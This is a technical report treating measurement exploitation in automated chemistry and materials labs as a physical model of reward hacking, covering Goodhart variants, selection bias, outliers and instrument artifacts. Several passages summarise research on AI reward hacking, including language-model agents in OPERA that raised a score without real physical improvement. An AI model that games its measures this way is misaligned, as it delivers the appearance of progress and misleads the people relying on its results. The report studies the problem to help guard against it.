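# Measurement exploitation in self-driving laboratories as a physical model of reward hacking

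## How a self-driving laboratory works, and what it means to exploit a measurement

A self-driving laboratory is a closed loop in which software chooses an experiment, automated equipment runs and measures it, and the result guides the next choice. Chemists and materials scientists build such laboratories because the possible recipes for a material far outnumber what anyone could try by hand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a drug-screening robot from 2015 that King helped build. King considers a robot that works through a fixed list of experiments to be only automation, because its results don't feed back into the choice of experiments.

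In a self-driving laboratory, the optimizer chooses the next experiment using the numbers that the instruments return. Those numbers often stand in for a property that is slower or harder to measure, so the optimizer can settle on conditions that raise the number without improving the material. This report calls that failure measurement exploitation. It resembles what AI researchers call reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure used to reward it without achieving what the measure stands for. The rest of the report examines how far the two are the same.

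### One cycle

A self-driving laboratory can use modest equipment. The one in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) used a commercial robot to mix dyes and a plate reader to measure how much light the mixtures absorbed, with the goal of matching a target absorbance spectrum. Either a standard optimization library or a commercial language model chose the mixtures. Six campaigns of 48 cycles each ran for more than 24 hours in total without human intervention. Little can go wrong with the measure in this case because the goal is itself an absorbance spectrum, which is what the plate reader measures.

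Solar cells, the running example here, are less convenient. Perovskites are crystalline semiconductors that a laboratory can deposit from solution as a thin film. The goal is an efficient cell, one that turns a large share of the sunlight's power into electricity, but measuring efficiency requires adding several more layers to the film and testing the finished cell electrically. Sonneveld, Bloem and Ehrler (2026) explain in *Closed-Loop Perovskite Optimization via High-Throughput Optical Proxy Metrics* that finishing every cell would hold up the loop, so their platform measures the films optically. Its first campaign tuned 20 processing parameters over 300 samples.

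A common optical signal is photoluminescence, the light a film gives off after a lamp or laser excites it. It is a sensible choice because defects in the film capture electric charges that would otherwise produce light, and, as *Shining Light on Photoluminescence Properties of Metal Halide Perovskites* (2020) explains, the same losses lower the voltage a cell can reach. Other things being equal, a dimmer film therefore usually means a worse cell.

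In *Optimizing Perovskite Thin-Film Parameter Spaces with Machine Learning-Guided Robotic Platform*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of loop on a robot named SPINBOT. In each round, the optimizer picks two or three sets of conditions, such as the spin speed, the volume of antisolvent (a liquid that makes the dissolved material crystallize) and the height from which the pipette releases it. The robot then spreads the solution on a spinning glass plate, adds the antisolvent and moves the plate to a hotplate. A spectrometer records the light from several points on the film. Software reduces those spectra to three numbers: the average brightness, how much the brightness varies across the film, and how much the peak wavelength varies. The optimizer adds these numbers to the earlier results and recalculates to pick the next conditions. Zhang and colleagues stopped after eight rounds.

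The step that turns spectra into numbers gets less attention than the robot arm and probably deserves more. Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, re-examined 203 gallium oxide films from an earlier self-driving campaign. That campaign had optimized the Urbach energy, a measure of optical quality based on how gradually a film's absorption fades below its band gap. A fixed script computes it by converting transmitted light into an absorption curve, fitting one straight line to locate the band gap and another just below it, and accepting the first fit that is good enough. The script returned a value for 183 films and failed on 20. A language-model agent supervising the script obtained values for 16 of those 20, nine of them purely by loosening the threshold for a good fit, and declined to give a value for the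 other four.

A script that fails outright is easy to notice because it leaves a number missing. Wakabayashi and Ogawa state that their study does not establish whether the agent would catch an analysis that finishes but returns a physically inappropriate value. An optimizer would treat that value like any other.

Some laboratories also merge several readings into one score. Berkeley Lab's AutoBot platform measures how much light a perovskite film transmits, how much it emits and how even the emission looks in an image, then combines all three into one number for film quality. Berkeley Lab (2025) reported that the operators stopped after sampling less than 1% of more than 5,000 possible combinations because new experiments no longer changed the predictions. That is a reasonable place to stop, but it shows only that the model's predictions of the score had stabilized, not whether the score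 tracks efficiency.

### How the optimizer picks the next experiment

The usual method is Bayesian optimization, which Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, break into six steps:

1. Collect some initial experiments.
2. Fit a surrogate model to them. This is a statistical model that predicts the reading of every untried experiment and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
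3. Use a rule, the acquisition function, to give every candidate experiment a value.
4. Pick the candidate with the highest value.
5. Run it and measure the result.
6. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate, and go round again.

The standard surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar recipes give similar readings, so its uncertainty is small near films that the laboratory has already measured and grows with distance from them. A popular acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best reading so far, counting any shortfall as zero:

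EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − y_best)]

Here f(x) is the surrogate's uncertain prediction for conditions x, and y_best is the best reading so far. Suppose the best film so far reads 100. The surrogate predicts 95 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 90 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 15. A has the higher prediction but almost no chance of passing 100, so its expected improvement is only about 0.004. B's expected improvement is about 2.3, so the robot makes B. The rule therefore leads the robot to try unfamiliar recipes as well as promising ones.

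Wakabayashi and Otsuka write each observation as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the material's response and ε is noise, which averages zero in the simplest version. Anything that shifts the reading by the same amount each time the robot repeats a recipe ends up in f, and the surrogate cannot distinguish it from the material's response. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that the method can optimize only the quantity that people feed into the surrogate, and they count the analysis of raw data as an essential part of the loop. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best old ones, has the same problem if it works from the same readings, so the limitation has little to do with Bayesian statistics.

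### The property, the reading and the gap between them

A small piece of notation keeps these things apart:

M(x) = T(x) + b(x) + e

The conditions of the experiment, x, include the spin speed and the antisolvent in the running example. T(x) is the true property the experimenters want to improve. For the solar-cell film, it is the efficiency of the finished cell, rescaled to the units of the reading. M(x) is the reading, which is whatever the instrument and its analysis software report, including any combined score like AutoBot's. The optimizer receives M(x) but never T(x).

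The reading differs from the true property by two terms. Random error, e, covers detector noise, lamp flicker and specks of dust. The measurement artifact, b(x), depends on the conditions. For the film, b(x) is the extra brightness a recipe produces without improving the cell. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a similar model, M = G + ξ, with a goal G and one discrepancy term ξ. This report splits the discrepancy in two because repeating a measurement affects the two terms differently. If the robot makes the same film n times, e varies and its average shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n, but b(x) stays the same.

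Richter, Abdi-Jalebi and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing photoluminescence yields in lead halide perovskites*, suggest how large b(x) could be. Perovskite bends light strongly, so light escapes from a flat film into air only if it strikes the surface within about 22 degrees of the perpendicular. The rest reflects back inside, where the film can reabsorb it. The team coated the same precursor solution onto flat glass and onto textured glass. The flat film emitted 20% as many photons as it absorbed, and the textured film 57%. Most of that gap comes from the difference in how easily light escapes. The glass was textured deliberately, but *Revealing the internal luminescence quantum efficiency of perovskite films* (2020) finds that a film's thickness and surface roughness also govern how much trapped light scatters out, and a change of recipe can alter both.

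Part of the 37-point gain may be a real improvement in T, because Richter and colleagues argue that textured layers can also improve real solar cells by letting more light escape, which raises the voltage. There is also no sign that this artifact distorted the SPINBOT results. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in absorption between their films, which suggests that thickness stayed constant, and they built complete cells afterwards. The best cell from the Bayesian search reached 21.6% efficiency, against 21.0% for the best from an earlier step-by-step search and 19.4% for a reference cell made entirely by hand, so brightness was a decent guide in that campaign. The electrical test of the cells is an independent measurement because it measures the property through a different physical principle and the optimizer does not use the result.

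Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that instruments drift and reagents vary between lots. Drift depends on the date more than on the recipe, so it doesn't fit neatly into either term of the equation. Repeat measurements share the same drift if they are made on the same afternoon, but not if they are made a month apart.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and measurement exploitation

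The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: picking the highest value of an imperfect measure also picks out favorable noise.
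- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the system, and the intervention itself breaks the link between measure and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits or corrupts the measure.

They add that the variants often occur together. In the notation above, e alone is enough to cause regressional failure, while extremal failure needs a b(x) that grows large somewhere in the search space. The causal variant is always a risk in a laboratory, because the robot makes its candidates instead of only choosing among existing films.

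Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law in machine learning. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes it as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly, and gives the example of a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups and never finished its race. Different kinds of algorithms produce this behavior. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how simulated creatures meant to evolve the ability to walk instead evolved into tall, rigid structures, and how reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) comes closest to the language of a laboratory when it describes a system that improves a measured objective "by exploiting omissions or artifacts". It also warns against pooling the different mechanisms into a single rate.

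Measurement exploitation, the laboratory counterpart of reward hacking, means selecting experimental conditions because they raise the reading through an artifact, with or without intent. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured something very close to this. They let language-model agents run optical experiments and compared the score available to the agents with a physical reference that the agents never received. A decision counted as a failure if the score rose by more than its repeat-to-repeat tolerance while performance against the reference showed no such improvement. Depending on the task, 23.6% to 39.0% of decisions failed when the score was the only feedback, compared with 0.9% to 1.9% when the agents also received checks on specific physical conditions. The agents made these decisions in digital twins, software copies of the apparatus, so they could encounter only the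 flaws that the simulations contained. The rates also describe single decisions, not how often a whole campaign would settle on an artifact.

Measurement exploitation differs from ordinary measurement error in that a search selects for the error. If a rough patch makes one film in a routine batch look too bright, the laboratory has made an ordinary measurement error. If an optimizer keeps returning to a recipe that produces rough patches, because of the brightness, it is exploiting the measurement.

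Exploiting a measurement differs from fraud, which requires someone to know that the number misleads and to want it to. The genetic algorithm that produced a radio receiver when its designers wanted an oscillator had no beliefs about oscillators. Rogero likewise notes that simple learning algorithms find their exploits more or less by accident.

Measurement exploitation is hardest to distinguish from a badly chosen goal, where the reading is accurate but measures the wrong thing. For example, a bright film might have very few defects, but the cell could still perform poorly because charge cannot pass from the film into the contacts. The optical reading would be right about the defects, but people would have asked for the wrong quantity. If T is defined as cell efficiency, the equation would include this gap in b(x), along with the light from rough surfaces. So anyone who applies the term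 has to say first what the reading should stand for. For a proxy like photoluminescence, people could reasonably disagree about how much of the fault lies with the instrument and how much with the choice of goal.

This report examines the claim that self-driving laboratories are a physical model of reward hacking in software. The claim is appealing because the flaw is in optics or chemistry rather than in a programmer's reward function, the optimizer is often too simple for anyone to suspect it of scheming, and T is a physical quantity that can be measured, though doing so takes resources. An obvious objection comes from King's survey. King argues that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not try to deceive experimenters. That seems right, and it means that nature cannot be the agent with its own goals that the adversarial variant requires.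 The other three variants don't require a deceiver. For example, the extra light from a rough film is real, but the laboratory mistakenly counts it as efficiency.

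## Choosing the best reading: errors that come from luck

A laboratory can overrate its best film even if its spectrometer has no bias. If the artifact term b(x) is zero, the reading is M = T + e, the true property plus a random error that averages zero. Each reading is then unbiased, but the highest of many tends to overstate the film's true property, because the top film usually got there partly by being good and partly by luck.

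Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is the regressional failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Their simplest illustration, which the entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all truly worth zero, each with an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* that paper (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but the disappointment still shrinks as the true values move further apart, because luck then determines the choice less often.

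### How far to discount a high reading

The right discount depends on two variances. One is var(T), the spread of the true property across candidates, and the other is var(e), the spread of the errors. Suppose that T and e are independent and normally distributed, and measure everything from the average candidate, so that T and M both average zero. Now look for a fraction k that leaves the remainder T − kM uncorrelated with the reading:

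cov(T − kM, M) = var(T) − k[var(T) + var(e)] = 0

The first term is just var(T) because the error has no connection with the true property. Solving for k gives

k = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

When two quantities are jointly normal, zero correlation means that they are independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the reading happens to be, and

E[T | M = m] = k·m

Statisticians call k the shrinkage factor. It is close to 1 when the films differ a lot and the instrument adds little noise, so the laboratory can use the reading with little correction. If the films hardly differ, k is close to 0 and the ranking is mostly due to chance.

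If both variances are 1, k is one half and the readings have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula is within 0.01 of the exact values, which are 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. Multiplying these values by √2 gives an average reading of about 3.55 for the highest-reading candidate of 100 and 5.45 for the highest of 10,000. The average true values are half as large, about 1.77 and 2.72.

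The overstatement has grown from 1.77 to 2.72, but the chosen film has also improved by nearly a full standard deviation. Under these assumptions, more search increases the error in the best reading and also finds a better film. Noise still leads to a worse choice of film, because a search with a perfect instrument would have found one with a true value of 2.51 among the first 100.

Whether this counts as Goodhart's law is debatable. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out that the statistical relation between measure and goal still holds among the top candidates, whereas Goodhart's observation was about relations that break down. That seems right for normally distributed errors. A laboratory that wants only the best recipe should pick the highest reading. The reading causes harm when the laboratory publishes it as the film's quality or uses it to decide whether to continue the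 project.

### Errors with heavier tails than the property

This reassurance depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Normal tails fall off so fast that, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes, fewer than 1% of draws above four standard deviations also exceed five. A record reading is therefore more likely to combine a good film with a fairly lucky error than to come from one enormous error. If large errors become rare more slowly than large true values do, a record most likely comes from an ordinary film with an extreme error.

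Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove versions of both statements in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The paper is mainly about training language models, but two of its theorems cover plain selection, in which only candidates whose reading exceeds a threshold t are kept. They describe what happens to the average true value of those candidates as t rises, assuming that T and e are independent.

The favorable theorem requires the error's tail to fall off faster than any exponential, in the sense that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, goes to zero as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet this condition. If T also has a finite average and no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected candidates grows without bound.

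The unfavorable theorem requires the error to be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it. The tail of T must also be light enough that its ratio to the error's tail vanishes even after multiplication by t^p, for some p above 1. Under these conditions, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic. That is a strong word for a result no worse than picking at random, but it might be fair for a laboratory that has spent its whole budget on the search.

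In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze particular pairs of distributions. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the benign case, further selection keeps helping. They too assume in these results that the goal and the error are independent.

| True property | Error | Effect of stricter selection on the true property |
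|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising; the reading loses its value as a guide within the top group, but very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays flat (weak) |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection (strong) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising; the reading becomes an almost perfect guide |
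| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The reading eventually points the wrong way within the top group (strong) |

How strict selection must be before the strong form appears depends heavily on the distributions of the property and the error. If the property is uniformly distributed, the strong form can begin once the selected fraction is about as small as ε, the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the property's. It can take far stricter selection if both follow power laws, whose tails shrink only as a power of the value, so that extreme values are fairly common. In one such example with an ε of 1/256, the strong form appears only around the top one in four million, so a laboratory that makes a few hundred films will not see it.

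El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, selecting no smaller a fraction of candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between reading and property across all candidates. A correlation of 0.99 would permit picking the top 14%, and picking the top 1% would require 0.99995. Self-driving laboratories could hardly operate under that rule, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own theorem for normal errors shows that it is far too strict when the tails are light. The rule makes sense as a warning for instruments that sometimes give badly wrong readings.

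It also matters whether the error is independent of the true value, T. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* includes a counterexample in which T is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 for middling candidates (T between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. Although every error has a light tail and the instrument measures the best candidates perfectly, the expected true value of the selected candidates levels off as the threshold rises, because very high readings come almost entirely from the middling group. It would keep growing if every candidate had the same noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a harsher case, in which the worst candidates have the thickest error tails. Stricter selection then drives the goal down without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal. Cell efficiency can't fall without limit, but patchy,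 half-failed films probably do give more erratic readings than smooth ones, so it is quite plausible that error depends on true value.

### Which laboratory errors are heavy-tailed

Detector noise and lamp flicker are sums of many small disturbances, so a normal distribution describes them reasonably well. But faults can cause errors many times the usual scatter, for example when a pipette fails to dispense, a bubble scatters light in a well, or the software assigns one well's reading to its neighbor. *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt, 2017) also lists the mistakes people make when they copy settings and results by hand. A detector has a maximum reading, so its errors cannot strictly have an infinite tail, but Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded error as heavy-tailed in practice if it gets large enough and follows a heavy-tailed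 curve up to its limit.

The effect of a fault depends on whether it lowers or raises the reading. A missed dispense that leaves a well dark may hide a good recipe, while a fault that raises the reading puts a recipe at the top of the list.

An invented example shows that rare faults can make a larger search choose a worse film on average. Both variances stay at 1, but one reading in 100 also gets a spurious +10, regardless of the film. With 20 candidates, the winner's true value averages 1.09, compared with 1.32 without faults. With 200 candidates it drops to 0.59, because 87% of such campaigns have at least one fault and a faulty reading wins. With 10,000 candidates it climbs back to 1.77, because about 100 films get the same +10 and the choice among them again depends on true value and ordinary noise. This recovery depends on every fault being the same size, and may not happen if larger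 searches also turn up larger faults.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization turns harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. A laboratory is in a better position, since it can make the same film 50 times and measure the scatter. But the paper's argument still has some force for rare faults, because 50 repeats reveal very little about a fault that affects one film in 1,000, and a campaign of several hundred films has a fair chance of including such a film.

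### What a surrogate model does with a lucky reading

Bayesian optimization can allow for noise in its readings. If a Gaussian process has only one observation, its prediction at that recipe is exactly the k·m above, with the assumed variance of the material's response replacing var(T) and the assumed noise variance replacing var(e). Readings of nearby recipes act as partial repeats. Suppose that a film reads 3, both variances are 1, and the assumed correlation between the true values of this recipe and its neighbor is 0.9. The film's reading alone gives a prediction of 1.5. Adding a reading of 0.5 from the neighbor lowers the prediction to 1.26, while adding a reading of 3 instead raises it to 1.97.

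The model therefore discounts lucky readings automatically, but expected improvement uses the best reading so far, y_best, without any discount. One lucky film can then set y_best above what any recipe can truly achieve, which makes candidates close to that value look less worthwhile than they are. Researchers may also be tempted to publish this raw maximum.

The other gap is the noise assumption. Suppose a bubble makes an ordinary film read 10. If the laboratory sets the model's noise variance to 0.01, the model predicts 9.9 for that recipe and 8.9 for its neighbor, and the robot will run its next experiments in that area. Even with the right variance for ordinary noise, 1, the predictions are 5.0 and 4.5, still far too high for a property whose standard deviation is 1, because a Gaussian model shrinks every reading by the same fraction, however implausible the reading is. Later films from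 the area will read low and pull the prediction down, but the campaign will have used experiments on them. SPINBOT, with eight rounds of two or three recipes each, would have had few to spare.

Martinez-Cantin and colleagues point out that Bayesian optimization is efficient because it uses all its past readings, but this also means an outlier keeps affecting the model. Gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms effectively use only recent readings, so the effect of a bad one fades. A common remedy is to model the noise with a Student-t distribution instead of a normal one. The two look similar in the middle, but the Student-t has thicker tails, so the model can treat an extreme reading as an outlier. Such a model can reject up to m outliers if it has at least 2m observations.

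In their experiments, this remedy alone often gave suboptimal results. They did better by using the Student-t model only to flag suspicious points, then fitting an ordinary Gaussian process to the rest. They never delete a point permanently, because later data sometimes show that a flagged reading was sound. They also run a number of experiments before they start flagging. If the model wrongly discards the latest reading, the optimizer is likely to choose the same conditions again, and the model may discard the new reading too. The first reading from a breakthrough recipe looks just like an outlier, and only making another film can show which it is.

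Some laboratories catch faulty measurements before they reach the optimizer. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a language-model agent runs the experiments and a separate check tests the width of a peak in each measurement. One suggested experiment failed the check with a width of 0.2782 ppm, and a retry narrowly failed with a width of 0.2152 ppm. At the operator's request, the agent started a third and final attempt under the same conditions, with instructions to send the result to the optimizer only if the measurement passed. If the check were on the yield, retrying until a measurement passed would select for yields that were high by luck. Checking peak width avoids this as long as measurements with narrow peaks aren't also more likely to have lucky yields.

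### Shrinking, repeating and reporting the repeat

The easiest remedy is to multiply the winning reading by k, which a laboratory can estimate from its own data. The variance among repeats of one recipe gives var(e), and subtracting that from the variance of all the readings gives var(T). The readings should come from the initial, unselected batch, because the optimizer's later choices cluster in one part of the search space.

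If every candidate has the same k, shrinkage lowers the expectations without changing which recipe wins. The order can change when some candidates have better data than others. With both variances at 1, a recipe with a single reading of 3.0 gets an estimate of 1.5, while one that averages 2.2 over four films gets 1.76. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give an extreme case, where the property has variance 1 and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal odds. A reading of −8 then almost certainly means a true value of 2, and a reading of 10.5 means 0.5, so the lower reading belongs to the better candidate. They note that the full calculation is often intractable and can be trusted only if the assumed distributions resemble the real ones. That assumption is weakest for rare faults.

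Measuring the winner again on a fresh film depends much less on a model being correct. The first reading won partly because its error was large and positive. The new film's error played no part in the selection and averages zero. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's first reading averages 3.55, while the repeat reading and the true value both average 1.77.

The laboratory should then report the repeat alone. Averaging the two readings gives 2.66, which is still too high by 0.89. Someone who trusts the model can multiply that average by two thirds, the shrinkage factor for two measurements, which also gives 1.77. This estimate is more precise than the repeat alone if the model's assumptions are right, but less safe if they are wrong. Repeating the top five films and reporting the best of the repeats would again tend to overstate the result, though by less.

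Replication can also come earlier, during the search. Averaging r independent measurements of each candidate divides the error variance by r:

k = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)/r)

With both variances at 1, four replicates raise k from 0.5 to 0.8. The best of 100 candidates then has a measured value of 2.80 and a true value of 2.24, so the overstatement falls from 1.77 to 0.56. The same 400 films could instead test 400 different recipes once each. The best of those would have a measured value of about 4.20 and a true value of 2.10, slightly less than the replicated winner's. If the error variance were a quarter as large, single measurements would find the better recipe, with a true value of 2.65 against 2.43. So replicating every candidate is better when the instrument is noisy. Otherwise the laboratory does better to test more recipes and repeat measurements only for the leading candidates.

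A replicate helps only if it repeats the step where the error arose. Wakabayashi and Otsuka count instrument fluctuations, variation between samples, and uncertainty in the automated analysis as noise. Suppose a quarter of var(e) comes from the detector and the rest from making the film. Reading the same film four times raises k only from 0.5 to 0.55, while making four new films raises it to 0.8. They add that the optimizer may propose repeating a recipe, which can confirm an apparent optimum, though some laboratories exclude tested conditions to force the search onto new ones.

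It also matters which machine makes the repeats, and when. In *Noise-aware optimization in nominally identical manufacturing and measuring systems*, Schenk, Hernández-del-Valle and colleagues (2026) studied three 3D printers of the same model with close serial numbers. The team had earlier found variation of up to 3% within one printer and up to 11% between printers. Four repeats on one printer do not remove that printer's offset. The offset is harmless if every candidate goes through the same machine, but if the laboratory spreads candidates over several, too many winners will come from the printer that happens to score high. Schenk and colleagues also found that parts made one after another generally varied more than parts made at the same time, so simultaneous repeats can make a process look steadier than it is.

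None of these remedies removes the artifact b(x), which is the same in every repeat, so the repeats agree and seem to confirm the reading. Shrinkage also fails, because the scatter among repeats does not include b(x). A laboratory that estimates its error from that scatter therefore counts the artifact's variation as part of var(T). If b(x) varies across recipes as much as T does and independently of it, then with enough repeats the laboratory would set k at 1 and accept the reading in full, when the correct factor is one half.

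## Searching too far: conditions in which the instrument stops tracking the property

An artifact that adds the same amount to every reading does not harm a search, because the ranking of recipes stays the same. A damaging artifact, b(x), is close to zero for nearly all recipes and large for a few. A laboratory that checks its instrument against a trusted method will usually test ordinary samples and find good agreement. The optimizer then searches for the highest readings, which are likely to come from the few recipes where b(x) is large.

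This is extremal failure, and Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In model insufficiency, people fit a relation to a limited range of data, and it is too simple to hold outside that range. For example, they fit a straight line to a response that curves, and selection pushes into the range where the curvature matters. In a change of regime, the relation is correct for the range where people learned it, but a different process takes over beyond some boundary. Chemistry has many such boundaries. For example, a solution can hold a substance only up to the solubility limit, beyond which the excess comes out as solid particles.

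### A precipitate that reads as product

A spectrophotometer sends light through a sample, measures how much arrives at the other side and reports the loss on a logarithmic scale as absorbance. For a clear solution, the Beer–Lambert law says that absorbance is proportional to concentration:

A = ε·ℓ·c

Here ε is how strongly the dissolved substance absorbs light, ℓ is the distance the light travels through the sample, and c is the concentration. Given ε and ℓ, a laboratory can calculate c from the reading.

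Solid particles scatter light away from the detector, which the instrument cannot distinguish from absorption. Polazzo, Schwarzer and Hubbuch (2026), in *UV-derived scattering as a high-throughput readout*, treat the measured absorbance as real absorption plus a scattering term kλ⁻ⁿ, where λ is the wavelength and n is about 4 for particles much smaller than the wavelength. They estimate k and n between 310 and 340 nanometers, where the molecules in their samples absorb almost nothing, and subtract the extrapolated curve from the rest of the spectrum. If n is 4, a scattering signal of 0.10 at 320 nanometers implies 0.17 at 280 nanometers, where laboratories often measure protein.

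Suppose an optimizer varies the solvent and dose to dissolve as much of a drug as possible, with absorbance as its only feedback. Up to the solubility limit, more drug dissolves and the reading rises with it. Beyond the limit, the dissolved amount levels off or falls as crystals grow, but the cloudiness adds to the reading, so the cloudy recipes score best. Calibration would not reveal this, because chemists normally make calibration standards from clear solutions. *A Rational Design of a Biphasic Dissolution Setup* describes a real drug test with this problem, in which software corrects the spectra for scattering from precipitates.

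The correction, too, works only within a certain range. *Molecular fingerprinting of nanoparticles in complex media with non-contact photoacoustics* reports an experiment that added plastic beads, 0.5 to 10 micrometers wide, to identical copper sulfate solutions. The scattering depended in a complicated way on both bead size and wavelength, so a formula that suits fine particles may fail for coarse ones. A colored by-product that absorbs between 310 and 340 nanometers would also spoil the fit. A cruder check is to look for any signal above 320 nanometers, where, according to *Quality assessment and optimization of purified protein samples*, a protein solution without aggregates should not absorb.

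### An impurity under the product's peak

High-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) pumps a mixture through a packed column, from which different compounds emerge at different times. A detector records the absorbance of what emerges, and the area under the product's peak gives the yield. *Calibration-free reaction yield quantification by HPLC with a machine-learning model* (McDonald, Koscher et al., 2024) describes how an autonomous chemistry platform at MIT automates this measurement. A mass spectrometer detects when a compound with the product's mass emerges. Software then fits the absorbance around that time with a single compound, adding a second and a third if the fit is poor. The yield estimates are typically within 20% of the correct value.

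The software can separate overlapping peaks unless the compounds emerge almost together or have indistinguishable spectra. If both are true of an impurity, a single compound would explain the data perfectly, so the software would classify the peak as pure. This could easily happen when the product reacts further at a part of the molecule that has little effect on how it absorbs light.

In an invented example, a mild recipe converts 60% of the starting material into product and makes nothing else. A hotter recipe yields 40% product and 30% of a look-alike impurity that absorbs equally strongly. The detector reports a 60% yield for the mild recipe and 70% for the hotter one, so the optimizer raises the temperature. Calibrating with pure product wouldn't help, because the look-alike forms only in hot reactions.

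Sometimes the overlap is obvious. *Development of a 96-Well Electrophilic Allergen Screening Assay for Skin Sensitization* describes a test in which an allergenic chemical uses up a probe molecule, so the probe's signal should fall by between 0 and 100%. For one anthraquinone dye the fall was −176%, meaning the signal nearly tripled, probably because a reaction product had a signal of its own. The paper treats such results as inconclusive. It also notes that the test cannot detect when the new signal roughly replaces the lost one. An error that raised a measured yield from 40% to 70% would be harder to notice than an impossible number, because it would look like progress.

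### How more search can choose a worse film

With one change, the earlier example of picking the highest reading shows extremal failure. True values and random errors again average zero, each with a variance of 1. Suppose 0.1% of the possible conditions form a bad region, where the artifact adds 8 to the reading and the true value is −1, so readings there average 7. The laboratory tries conditions at random and keeps the film with the highest reading.

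| Conditions tried | Chance of meeting the bad region | Average reading of the chosen film | Average true value of the chosen film | Average true value if there were no bad region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.22 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.88 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 6.29 | 0.23 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.50 | −1.00 | 2.72 |

A small search rarely samples the bad region, so extra trials mostly find better films. The chance of sampling it at least once in n trials is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which at first grows almost in proportion to n. Trying more ordinary conditions helps less and less, and going from 100 trials to 1,000 adds only about 0.5. If the search includes one film from the bad region, that film is nearly always chosen, because the best ordinary reading among 1,000 averages only 4.6. The true value of the chosen film therefore peaks at a little under 100 trials,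 even though its reading keeps rising as trials are added. Beyond about 1,200 trials, the laboratory would do better on average to pick a film at random.

In about 37% of 1,000-trial campaigns, the search never reaches the bad region and the chosen film is worth about 2.3. In nearly all the others, the chosen film is worth −1, so the average of 0.23 does not describe a typical campaign.

The rare +10 faults in the earlier example affected films regardless of quality, so a very large search could still pick a good film from among the faulty ones. Every film in the bad region is worth −1, whereas the winner of 10,000 would be worth about 1.1 if true values there had the usual spread around zero. The harm therefore depends on a link between the artifact and the property. Many proofs about Goodhart's law exclude such a link by assuming that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak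 and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers definitions that do not need this assumption.

Calibration would almost certainly miss the bad region, because fifty films made under random conditions have a 95% chance of including none from it. Even a comparison across every possible condition would hardly show it, because the correlation between reading and true value is 0.69 with the region included and 0.71 without it. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failure especially worrying because the measure may show no sign of breaking down until optimization is strong.

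### Raising the reading by another route

Causal failure depends on how the optimizer raises the reading, and it can happen under ordinary conditions. If the optimizer finds a solar-cell film with fewer defects, both the cell and the reading improve. But a film with a rougher surface also raises the reading, because it lets more light escape, even though the defects are unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention because it acts on a link in the chain between the goal and the measure.

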